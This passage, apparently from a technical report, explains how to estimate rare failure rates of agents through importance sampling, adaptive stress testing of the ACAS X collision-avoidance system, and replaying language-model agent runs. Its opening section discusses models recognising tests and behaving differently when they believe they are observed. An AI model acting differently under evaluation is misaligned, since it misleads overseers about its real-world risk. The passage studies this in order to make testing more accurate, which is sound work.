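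Newer models are better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Within each family of commercial models, the newest one scored highest. The transcripts were mostly chats and coding sessions, and a war between State Alpha and State Beta is presumably much easier to recognise as artificial.

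*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two recent findings. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These findings make the objection less damaging than models' scores at recognising tests when asked would suggest. They don't remove it, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

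The possible error is easy to write down. Suppose agents take the scenario for a test in a share $r$ of runs, fail at rate $f_T$ in those runs, and fail at rate $f_R$ when they believe the situation is real. The simulation then measures

$$f=r f_T+(1-r)f_R.$$

More runs give a better estimate of $f$, but they don't show how the failure rate differs between runs where the agents suspect a test and runs where they don't. Suppose the purchasing team has 3,000 clean runs, which puts the upper bound on $f$ at 0.1%. If the agents never fail when they suspect a test, and they suspect one in 90% of runs, their failure rate with real orders could be as high as 1%. If they suspect one in 99% of runs, it could be 10%. In a war game, $f$ could just as easily overstate the real failure rate, because models might launch missiles only when they believe the crisis is simulated.

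One way to check is to alter the model's internal activations. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then changed its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Testers who can't alter activations can repeat Rivera and colleagues' comparison, but they should count runs with nuclear use instead of averaging escalation scores. To distinguish a 10% rate from a 20% rate, they would need about 200 runs of each version, twenty times as many as in the original comparison.

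## Finding and counting the failures of simulated drivers and robots

Payne's war games showed how deadlines affected GPT-5.2 because Payne had thought to include deadlines, but testers can't always guess which conditions are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a program to find dangerous conditions. They also showed that a deliberately unrepresentative set of runs can still give an accurate estimate of the ordinary failure rate.

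Their two agents had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and were not language models. One drove a car around a randomly generated racetrack, and a run failed if the car hit a wall. The other had to keep a jointed humanoid body standing, and a run failed if the body's head dropped below 0.7 metres. The testers could choose the starting condition of each run (the shape of the track or the initial pose) but not the random events that followed.

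They treated failure search and risk estimation as separate tasks. Failure search means finding a starting condition on which the agent fails, in as few runs as possible. Risk estimation means measuring how often the agent fails when starting conditions occur at their ordinary frequencies. A search can succeed by finding the same weakness every time, which is enough for someone who wants a bug to fix. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs a risk estimate, which has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion.

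### Learning from weaker versions

Both tasks rely on a failure predictor, a small neural network that takes a starting condition and outputs the probability that the agent will fail. The network must be trained on examples of failures, but the fully trained humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 ordinary runs. Collecting thirty failures this way would have taken over three million runs, while the agent's entire training took fewer than 300,000.

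Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. The training log already contained these failures, so collecting them required no extra runs. They left out the very beginning of training, when the agent failed too often for its failures to be informative. For each run, they also gave the predictor the stage of training and the amount of random noise the training software had added to the agent's actions.

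A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ is the difficulty of the start $x$ and $h$ is the general weakness of version $\theta$ of the agent. A version that is 100 times as weak provides 100 times as many failures for learning $g$. The predictor's estimate of $h$ for the finished agent may be far off, but that error multiplies all its predictions by the same factor, so the hardest starts still rank highest. This assumes that the finished agent has trouble with the same starts as earlier versions.

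The search then works as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses.
2. Score them all with the predictor, which takes far less time than running the agent.
3. Run the agent on the start with the highest score.
4. If it doesn't fail, draw a new set and repeat.

Drawing a new set of starts each time protects against a predictor that is wrong about which start is worst. If the predictor were perfect, rerunning the single worst start until the agent failed would be fastest.

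| Average runs needed to find a failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Starts chosen by the predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

The figures are medians for five agents, with the range in brackets. Testing the typical humanoid with 10,000 random runs would have found no failure about 91% of the time. The saving in time is smaller than the saving in runs because the predictor needs training. For the humanoid, 6 minutes of guided testing plus 70 minutes of training replaced 77 hours of random testing.

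The researchers also tried replaying the starting poses that had made the humanoid fall during training. This took a median of 10,000 runs to find a fall. One of the five agents had learned to handle all of those poses, so replaying them found no falls, even though the agent still fell from others.

### Importance sampling

A guided search makes failures look far more common than they are. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let $p(x)$ be the ordinary probability of start $x$, $f(x)$ the probability that the agent fails from it, and $q(x)$ the probability with which the testers choose it. The ordinary failure rate $R$ is

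$$R=\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The second sum only multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, but it can be read as an average over starts drawn from $q$, in which each failure counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. After $n$ runs, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals $R$. This holds for any $q$ that gives some chance to every start from which the agent can fail.

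Suppose one in 1,000 of the purchasing team's orders is hard, perhaps because only one supplier has the chairs. The team fails on 10% of hard orders and never on the others, so its failure rate is one in 10,000. A hundred ordinary runs would almost certainly include no failures. If the testers make half of the orders hard, they should see about five failures in 100 runs. Each failure has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$, so the estimate is $5\times0.002/100$, or one in 10,000. It would typically be off by about 44%, because the number of failures varies by chance. To get the same accuracy with ordinary orders, the testers would need about 53,000 runs.

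The best choice of $q$ minimises the variance that each run contributes,

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2f(x)}{q(x)}-R^2,$$

and Uesato and colleagues show that this makes $q(x)$ proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. If two starts are equally common, and the agent always fails from one and fails from the other 1% of the time, testers should choose the first ten times as often, not a hundred times. The second start deserves the extra runs because its outcome is less certain.

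The software draws an ordinary start and keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted failure probability. Otherwise it discards the start without running the agent. Errors in the predictor make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as no predicted probability is zero.

### How much the estimates improved

The researchers counted how many runs each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The number fell from 11,000 to 750 for driving (about 14-fold) and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid (about 34-fold). These reductions are smaller than those for finding a single failure, which were about 200-fold and 3,100-fold, because an estimate of the rate must also account for the less productive starts.

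Ordinary testing requires enough runs to produce about five failures on average. With fewer runs, testers would too often see only one failure or none and underestimate the failure rate. For the typical humanoid, five failures take about 550,000 runs.

To find the true failure rates, the researchers also made 5 million ordinary driving runs and 20 million ordinary humanoid runs, which was possible only because the simulations took little compute. The results are strong evidence that the method worked for these agents.

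They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the versions, so it could not rank those 36. With the guided estimates, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would typically have chosen with random testing. The last version was not the safest, because reliability rose and fell during training.

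### How an estimate can be wrong without looking wrong

Suppose the purchasing team's testers are mistaken about the easy orders, and the team fails on one in 5,000 of them. Easy orders are so common that the true failure rate is now about three in 10,000. A hundred runs include about 50 easy orders, so 99% of the time none of them fails, and the estimate is still near one in 10,000, a third of the true rate. The other 1% of the time, an easy order fails with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 2%, nearly 70 times the true rate. Over many tests, the estimates average out to the true rate, but the testers will run only one test, and its estimate will almost certainly be too low.

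Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that such an error can be invisible in the data. In their example, a system fails if a random disturbance is too high or too low, and the testers know about only one of these dangers. Suppose the disturbance has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails above 3 or below −2. The true failure rate is about 2.4%. Testers who know only about the upper danger might draw disturbances from a distribution centred on 3. Half of their runs would fail, but their estimates of the failure rate would consistently be close to 0.13%, about 18 times too low, because they would draw a value below −2 only about once in 3.5 million runs.

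Uesato and colleagues argued that their predictor covered all the important failures, because a neglected region would have made their estimates vary wildly. Arief and colleagues' result weakens this argument, since this variation appears only once a run happens to fail in the neglected region. The comparison with millions of ordinary runs is much better evidence that the predictor covered them.

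A common safeguard is to include some runs from ordinary starts, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when estimating rare errors by language models. If a share $\lambda$ of the runs use ordinary starts, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. This prevents the worst swings in the estimate, but it doesn't help much with the purchasing example, where no weight was above 2 anyway. By the rule of three, fifty clean runs on easy orders give an upper bound of about 6% on their failure rate. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 clean runs on easy orders, which they were hoping to avoid. Importance sampling saves runs only if there is good reason to trust the predictor when it rates a start as safe.

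Arief and colleagues' remedy is to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, then treat everything inside it as a failure. The bound is guaranteed to hold only if making a dangerous condition more extreme never makes it safe. That is plausible for the speed of an approaching car, but it is hard to say what "more extreme" would mean for the wording of a supplier's message.

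### Do weaker agents fail in the same places?

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested Uesato and colleagues' search on agents that park a car, walk as a humanoid and drive on a road. They compared it with replaying failures from training and with a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and combines those failures to raise the predicted chance of failure.

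| Failures in 100 tests | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uesato and colleagues' search | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Replayed training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| Genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The predictor helped in two of the three tasks, but by much less than in the original experiments. These agents failed in about one random test in 100, so no method could have improved on random testing by more than a hundredfold. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that the search did poorly on the humanoid because 47 continuous numbers describe each start, and random draws rarely produce a hard combination.

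Most of the 42 driving failures were variations on the same mistake. Another search, which changed one training failure at a time, found only 11 failures, but they were much more varied. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) builds on this work by making variety among the tests a second goal of the search.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the central assumption more directly by rerunning starts from the training logs of similar agents with the finished agent. The outcome changed for 2.0% of starts in parking, 7.9% for the humanoid and 10.0% in driving. Most starts pass both times, which keeps these percentages low. Of the starts that the logs listed as failures, the finished agent passed about 60% in parking and with the humanoid, and 38% in driving. More than half of the finished humanoid's failures came from starts that the log listed as passes.

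Some of these changes are due to chance, since each start was rerun only once, and a start that fails half the time will change its outcome in half of all reruns. Even so, the old failures were clearly an imperfect guide, though still a useful one. Ranking random starts with a simple predictor found an average of 2.0 new failures in 50 parking tests, 11.6 with the humanoid and 4.2 in driving. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and driving and at most four with the humanoid.

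Xu and colleagues improved on this with a predictor that learns how a run unfolds step by step, instead of predicting the outcome directly from the start. Averaging ten such predictors raised the numbers to 6.6, 21.5 and 12.2. But when they combined their predictor with a genetic search in driving, 33 of about 37 failures exactly repeated ones already in the log, which shows that counting repeats can make a search look much better than it is.

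There are at least two ways to keep a predictor up to date. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) collect failures from the current version of a robot and, in tasks with several rounds of training, collect new ones after each update. When the current version rarely fails, near misses can help train the predictor. Biagiola and Tonella had only 13 usable failures in their driving agent's log, so they trained a predictor on how far the car strayed from the centre of the road. It found 10 failures in 100 tests, compared with 2 from replaying the log.

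*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two searches of this general kind found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random simulation had found none.

### Changing what happens during a run

Choosing how a run starts isn't enough when the danger comes from what others do later. In traffic, testers would like to control the surrounding cars, but this involves far more choices than picking a track. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, point out that importance sampling becomes exponentially less efficient as the number of altered variables grows. They therefore change the behaviour of only a few cars at critical moments, and let the cars drive normally otherwise. This suits traffic because about 91.5%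 of fatal injuries on American roads in 2018 happened in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a neural network learned when a surrounding car should make a dangerous move. On a simulated two-lane highway, this raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 in 10 million tests to 3.21 in 1,000. After the results were weighted, the estimated crash rate matched the one from 234 million ordinary tests. The method reached a set precision in about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

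In one version of the training, the network learned to cause more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate fell below the true rate. Causing more crashes does not necessarily improve the estimate, because the network may be causing the same few kinds repeatedly.

The same problem would arise in a team of agents. Suppose the purchasing team passes 20 messages in a run and each has a 1% chance of being lost. If testers raise this to 50% for every message, the run's weight is the product of 20 factors, one per message. Each lost message contributes $0.01/0.5=0.02$ and each delivered one contributes $0.99/0.5=1.98$. If the team fails only when the supplier's warning is lost and everything else arrives, the testers will almost never see the failure, because only about one run in 52,000 loses exactly one message. When such a run occurs, its weight is about 8,700.

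Deleting one randomly chosen message per run would be much better. Ordinary runs lose exactly one message 16.5% of the time, so multiplying the failure rate in these tests by 0.165 gives the contribution of single losses to the overall rate. Runs that lose no messages, or several, need separate tests. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a more flexible method, in which the chance of each disturbance depends on the current state of the run. This method gave more accurate estimates than earlier ones on four tasks.

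### What a team of language model agents would need

The first requirement is that some starts really are much more dangerous than others. The most that testers can save by choosing starts is roughly a factor of

$$\frac{R}{\left(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\right)^2}.$$

In the example with hard orders, this is about 1,000. If every order has the same chance of failure, it is 1, and choosing orders saves nothing. The coding agents in an earlier section fall in between, because their successes were concentrated in particular tasks but about half of the variance was between runs of the same task.

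When failures depend mainly on which words the agents happen to produce, testers have to change the probabilities of those words. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) do this for single models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They alter the model's weights to make the rare event more common, then correct for the change. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion, but only in models of at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and a team of agents would multiply the number of words to correct for.

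Testers also need weaker versions of the team. A company that builds agents on someone else's model has no training log full of failures. It could use a smaller model, an older prompt or a team without its checking steps, but how closely their failures would match the current team's is an open question. A small model may misread a delivery date that a large one reads correctly, while the large one fails by trusting a plausible but false note. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) found that experience from testing one system can speed up the testing of a related one, but did not settle when this works. A quick check would be to run the current team on, say, 200 orders that the weaker team failed and 200 that it passed. If the current team fails about equally often on both, the weaker team's failures are a poor guide to the current team's.

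To turn failures found by guided search into a failure rate, testers have to know how often each kind of order occurs. Uesato and colleagues had a program that generated tracks with known probabilities. The purchasing team's testers would need records of real orders, and an error in those records would make the estimate wrong. If hard orders are twice as common as they are in the records, the true failure rate is twice the estimate.

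The judge would also have to be unusually accurate. A simulator can measure the height of a head, but a language model judging a transcript sometimes reports a failure that didn't happen. In the example with hard orders, one false alarm on an easy order counts as much as 1,000 real failures on hard ones, so people would have to check every failure with a large weight.

Finally, checking the result directly would take millions of ordinary team runs, which hardly any testers could do. They could instead try the method on a more common failure, such as ordering without a confirmed delivery date. If this happens in 1% of runs, 2,000 ordinary runs would produce about 20 cases, enough to notice if the guided estimate were several times too low. Failing this check would be a good reason not to use the method, although passing it wouldn't prove that the method works for rarer failures.

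## Stress testing an aircraft collision avoidance system

Uesato and colleagues chose how each run started and left the rest to chance. When two aircraft approach each other, much of the danger comes from what their pilots do over the next minute, so a search has to choose events throughout the run. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used such a search to find failures of ACAS X, software that detects an impending mid-air collision and tells the pilots how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system large airliners have carried since the 1990s.

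Real collisions are too rare to provide much evidence about collision avoidance software. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate for jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours. At current traffic, that is one collision every eight or nine years.

### Aircraft, pilots and software

A simulated encounter lasts up to 50 seconds and involves two or three aircraft, each with sensors, a pilot and its own copy of ACAS X. When a copy detects a threat, it issues an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" and sends a message to the other aircraft so that they don't both climb. The pilots obey every instruction, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

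Otherwise the pilots turn, climb and change speed at random, following a statistical model built from radar records of real traffic. These movements are the disturbances, the random events that the search can choose. Everything else in the simulation is deterministic, including the sensors, which have no random errors.

A run fails if two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other at the same time, which is called a near mid-air collision. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Counting near collisions makes failures easier to observe. Bishop similarly proposed counting car crashes instead of deaths.

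### How the adversary earns its reward

Adaptive stress testing uses an adversary, a program that learns by trial and error which disturbances lead to failure. Its goal is to find the most probable path to a failure. If $x_t$ is the disturbance in second $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation and $T$ is the length of the run, the adversary tries to solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

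The function $p$ is the disturbance model. It describes how probable each disturbance is in ordinary flight. The adversary learns from a reward that it receives every second:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{in every earlier second.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The logarithms sum to the logarithm of the product in the first formula, so a more probable path scores higher. The bonus has to be large enough that even a very improbable failure scores higher than a probable near miss. All failures get the same bonus, so once the adversary has found one, it can improve its score only by finding a more probable one.

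The distance $d$ lets the adversary learn before it finds its first failure. Without it, a run that misses by 600 feet counts as no closer to a failure than one that misses by six miles. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an adversary without such guidance may learn to choose only probable disturbances and never find a failure. For the purchasing team, a comparable measure might be how many days late the chairs would have been if the buyer had paid for them.

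### Steering a simulator by its seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, and Lee and colleagues couldn't read its internal state, or save it and return to it later. They worked around this by using a version of Monte Carlo tree search in which the adversary chooses a seed for each second of the run instead of choosing the pilots' movements directly.

1. Reset the simulation to the aircraft's starting positions.
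2. Choose a seed for the next second, either a new one or one that the search has already tried at this point.
3. Set the random number generator to that seed, draw the pilots' movements and advance the simulation by one second. The simulator reports how probable the movements were, how close the aircraft came and whether the run has failed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. When the path reaches a point that the search has never visited, choose random seeds from there to the end.
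5. Add up the rewards and use the total to update the average score of each choice along the path.
6. After a fixed number of runs, return the sequence of seeds with the highest total.

When the search reuses a seed in step 2, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the average score after that seed, $N$ is the number of visits to this point, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried the seed there and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials, which keeps the search from settling too early on the first promising path.

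Each seed always produces the same movements from the same state. The search can return to any earlier point, without access to the hidden state, by resetting the simulation and repeating the seeds that led there. The final list of seeds reproduces the whole failure for engineers to study. This works only if every random event in the simulator depends on the seed.

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated movements, so the search can't refine a path through small changes, such as making a turn slightly sharper. It also explores the early seconds much more thoroughly than the later ones. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, it tries about 320 seeds for the first second in 2,000 runs, which leaves few runs to explore what follows each one. The best path it finds usually includes a stretch of random seeds, so a more probable failure may well exist. In tests of a simulated self-driving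 car, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found more probable failures with deep reinforcement learning than with tree search.

### What the search found

| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | 100, drawn from the traffic model | 100, evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre |
| Runs per starting position | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Starting positions with a failure | 18 | 25 |

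The adversary was trying to cause failures, so 18% and 25% are not failure rates. The difference between them also doesn't measure the risk added by a third aircraft, because the three-aircraft encounters started from artificial positions and got half as many runs. In the other 82 two-aircraft starts, the search may have missed a failure, or none may have been possible.

Lee and colleagues also compared the search with random sampling on the two-aircraft encounters. They gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop, rather than the same number of runs, so the comparison includes the time spent on the search's extra calculations. The search found more failures as the time increased, and random sampling found none. Random sampling did find failures in a larger, separate test of a later version of ACAS X, where about 6 million encounters with varied starting positions gave a failure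 rate of 1.7 in 10,000.

Many of the two-aircraft failures came from unlucky timing. In one, ACAS X instructed the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second response delay, so the pilot began climbing from below, towards the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but the pilot's next delay left too little time. Other failures involved unusually fast turns or descents, or pilots who manoeuvred against an instruction during the delay before obeying it.

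The most interesting failure required three aircraft, so no number of runs with two aircraft could have exposed it. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with one telling the other not to climb or not to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages, and all three got the same instruction about how fast to climb. They obeyed and drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

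### Looking for failures that the old system avoids

Before replacing TCAS, the developers also wanted to know where ACAS X might do worse. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two copies of the simulation side by side, one with the new system and one with the old, and gives both the same seeds. The pilots make the same movements in both until the two systems issue different instructions. The adversary's total reward is

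$$R_E(e_1-e_2)-d_1(1-e_1)+d_2(1-e_2)+\sum_t\left(\log\rho_{1,t}+\log\rho_{2,t}\right),$$

where $e_1$ is 1 if the new system fails and 0 otherwise, $d_1$ is its miss distance and $\rho_{1,t}$ is the probability density of the disturbance in second $t$. The terms with a 2 have the same meanings for the old system. The adversary does best when the new system fails and the old one keeps the aircraft far apart.

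Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft starts and kept the ten best paths from each, then swapped the roles of the two systems.

| | Paths with a failure, out of 27,000 | Starts with a failure, out of 2,700 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't | 39 | 22 |

The researchers found it reassuring that the search found 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X. The number of starts that led to failures is a better basis for comparison, because paths from the same start can be variations on a single failure. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would still occur about 5% of the time, so this is only moderate evidence that ACAS X is safer. Random sampling gives much stronger evidence. Over 75 million simulated encounters, the failure rate was 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS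 X.

The individual failures are more useful because they show what the developers gave up for that improvement. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS instructed both pilots early enough to keep the aircraft apart, but ACAS X waited too long. ACAS X tends to wait because its designers wanted to avoid unnecessary alerts, and it issued about half as many as TCAS in one large set of encounters. In another encounter, TCAS issued instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed those instructions. Because of the pilots' delays, the aircraft crossed three times before the near collision. ACAS X avoided the near collision by acting slightly earlier and not reversing its instructions.

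A company could use the same method when it changes the purchasing team's prompt. It could search for orders on which only the new version fails, which would show what the change broke even if the average failure rate improved.

### Any system can be made to fail

One objection to adversarial testing is that a sufficiently powerful adversary can make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues accept this, giving the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane too late for any driver to avoid it. We therefore learn little about a system from a failure found by an unconstrained search.

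All failures earn the same bonus, but the reward also includes the probability of the path, so the search favours an ordinary sequence of turns over a suicidal dive. However, the reward doesn't set a minimum probability. If the only failures possible from some starting position are far-fetched, the search returns the most likely of them, and someone still has to decide whether it matters. In several encounters, for instance, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft just as they were about to pass. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier in case this happened, but that would have caused more alerts in ordinary flights.

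The ranking also depends on how accurate the disturbance model is. Lee and colleagues think that the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive an earlier warning of nearby traffic that the simulation leaves out. The model also doesn't account for how the aircraft reached their starting positions. One failure involved a fairly modest sequence of turns, but it began from a position that real aircraft might never reach.

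The opposite error, leaving a disturbance out of the model, is more worrying because the adversary can't choose that disturbance. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The simulated pilots always obey TCAS after a few seconds, so this search could never have found that accident. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) lists similar limits for its own method of searching for failures, which requires a known distribution of disturbances and finds only failures that the simulator can represent.

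Even a modest error in the model can change which failure the search returns. Suppose each of the purchasing team's 20 messages has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the supplier withdraws its offer after payment in one run in 1,000. The team fails if the supplier withdraws or if any two messages get lost. A run in which the supplier withdraws and every message arrives has a probability of about 1 in 1,200, while a run that loses two particular messages and has no other disturbance has a probability of about 1 in 12,000, so a perfect search would return the withdrawal. But if messages actually get lost 5% of the time, the probabilities become about 1 in 2,800 and 1 in 1,000, and the most likely failure is the loss of two messages.

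The developers of ACAS X had nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States, but nobody has comparable records of the messages that purchasing agents receive. If a hostile supplier picks the worst moment to lie, the usual frequency of false messages is irrelevant. Testers worried about such attacks should care about any failure that an attacker could cause with reasonable resources, however rarely it would happen by accident.

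### The most likely path and the total failure rate

The failure rate is the sum over all paths that end in failure:

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_{\text{failing paths}}\ \prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t).$$

(For continuous disturbances such as turn rates, the sum becomes an integral.) Adaptive stress testing looks for the largest term. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that no other failing path can be more probable than that one. This limits each path's probability but not their total, since there can be an enormous number of failing paths.

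In the purchasing example with a 1% loss rate, there are 190 ways to lose two of the 20 messages. Together, these losses cause the team to fail in about 1.6% of runs, compared with 0.1% for withdrawals. The search would return the withdrawal because it is the most probable single path, even though lost messages cause about 16 times as many failures. Fixing that path would barely improve the team's reliability.

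The densities that Lee and colleagues report can help rank paths that have the same length and the same kinds of disturbance, but they are not failure rates. The path with the unlucky altitude crossing has a density of $5.3\times10^{-18}$, which doesn't mean that such an encounter happens once in $10^{17}$ flights. A density depends on the units of measurement, and it becomes tiny for any long path. For example, if a single disturbance each second follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, its density never exceeds 0.4, so even the most likely 40-second path has a density of about $0.4^{40}$, or $10^{-16}$.

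Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* recommends importance sampling for estimating the total failure rate. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) and *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) present methods for sampling many failures in proportion to their probability, because searches for a single best path tend to keep returning to that path. A representative set of failures would show the purchasing team's testers that lost messages were the main problem, but they would still need a separate calculation to find out how often the team fails.

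### How the developers combined the methods

Katz and colleagues describe random sampling and stress testing as separate parts of validating collision avoidance systems. Engineers build a model of ordinary encounters from radar data and sample millions from it to estimate the nominal failure rate. When failures are too rare for this, they use importance sampling. They then run stress tests, either with hand-picked extremes such as very high climb rates or with an adversary, to find weaknesses to fix.

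The developers need both stress testing and random sampling to decide what to change. A stress test can show that ACAS X acts too late when an aircraft climbs unusually fast, but not whether acting earlier would prevent more collisions than it would cause. To find that out, the developers have to change the software and repeat the random sampling. The ACAS X team alternated between measuring and adjusting for 15 months.

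Neither method can guarantee that no failures remain, and mathematical proofs can do so only under the assumptions of a simplified model. All of these methods can also represent the real world incorrectly in the same way, which is one reason to test real aircraft. The team flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to check the simulation, and then flew ACAS X for nine months in ordinary airspace. The flights led to further changes in the software. After deployment, each aircraft broadcasts a record of every avoidance instruction, so analysts can keep looking for problems.

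Lee and colleagues reported the failures they found to the development team, and the results became part of the case for certification. In September 2018, the American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

### Can language model agents be replayed by seed?

The search has to return to an earlier moment and try something different. With language model agents, a seed alone often isn't enough to recreate that moment, even if the tester controls the environment.

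Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored it with the original seed and compared what followed with the original run. The continuations differed at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time. They differed because the original run had already used some of the random number generator's output, while the restored run started the generator from the beginning. Saving the generator's position too removed every difference. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem.

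Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by setting a new seed every second. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports that a similar step helped when rerunning the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. With the declared seed set once at the start, 42 runs matched the original output, database changes and test results. Resetting the generator before every interaction raised that number to 68. Of the 29 mismatches with the single seed, 25 began with a small difference in text about when a login expires, and 24 of those runs still ended with the same database changes as the original. But Liu and Lu were replaying fixed code, and a live agent might respond differently to the changed text.

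The language model itself is a bigger obstacle. A model on the tester's own server can repeat its output exactly, and one that Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran did so in all 34 calls they compared. A hosted model, whose output can depend on other customers' traffic, did not repeat its output in any of four calls with the same seed, but four calls are very few, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, recommends recording a model's outputs instead of trying to regenerate them, and notes that some leading models don't let users set the temperature.

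Testers can replay a recorded failure exactly without calling the model. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replay some parts of a run from the record and run the rest live with new code. In six recorded failures with simulated model responses, their tests failed on the faulty code and passed after they added a safeguard. However, a recording covers only what happened in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of tool responses is not enough if the agent asks a different question.

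To search for failures, testers could replay a recording up to a chosen message, delete that message and let the agents continue live. ACAS X always responds to the same seeds in the same way, so one run is enough to score a path. But a team of agents using a hosted model may fail after the deletion in one run and recover in the next. If the team fails half the time, five continuations would reveal the weakness about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for one. At roughly a hundred model calls per run, as in the war games, testing 2,000 paths with five continuations each would take up to a million calls for a single starting position.

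Giving two versions of a team the same seed is also less useful than it was for the aircraft, because once their conversations differ, the same random number can select an unrelated word. Shah leaves matching randomness between diverging conversations for future work. Testers can still give both versions the same lost messages and broken tools, then run each version several times and compare how often it fails.

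## Injecting communication faults into teams of language model agents

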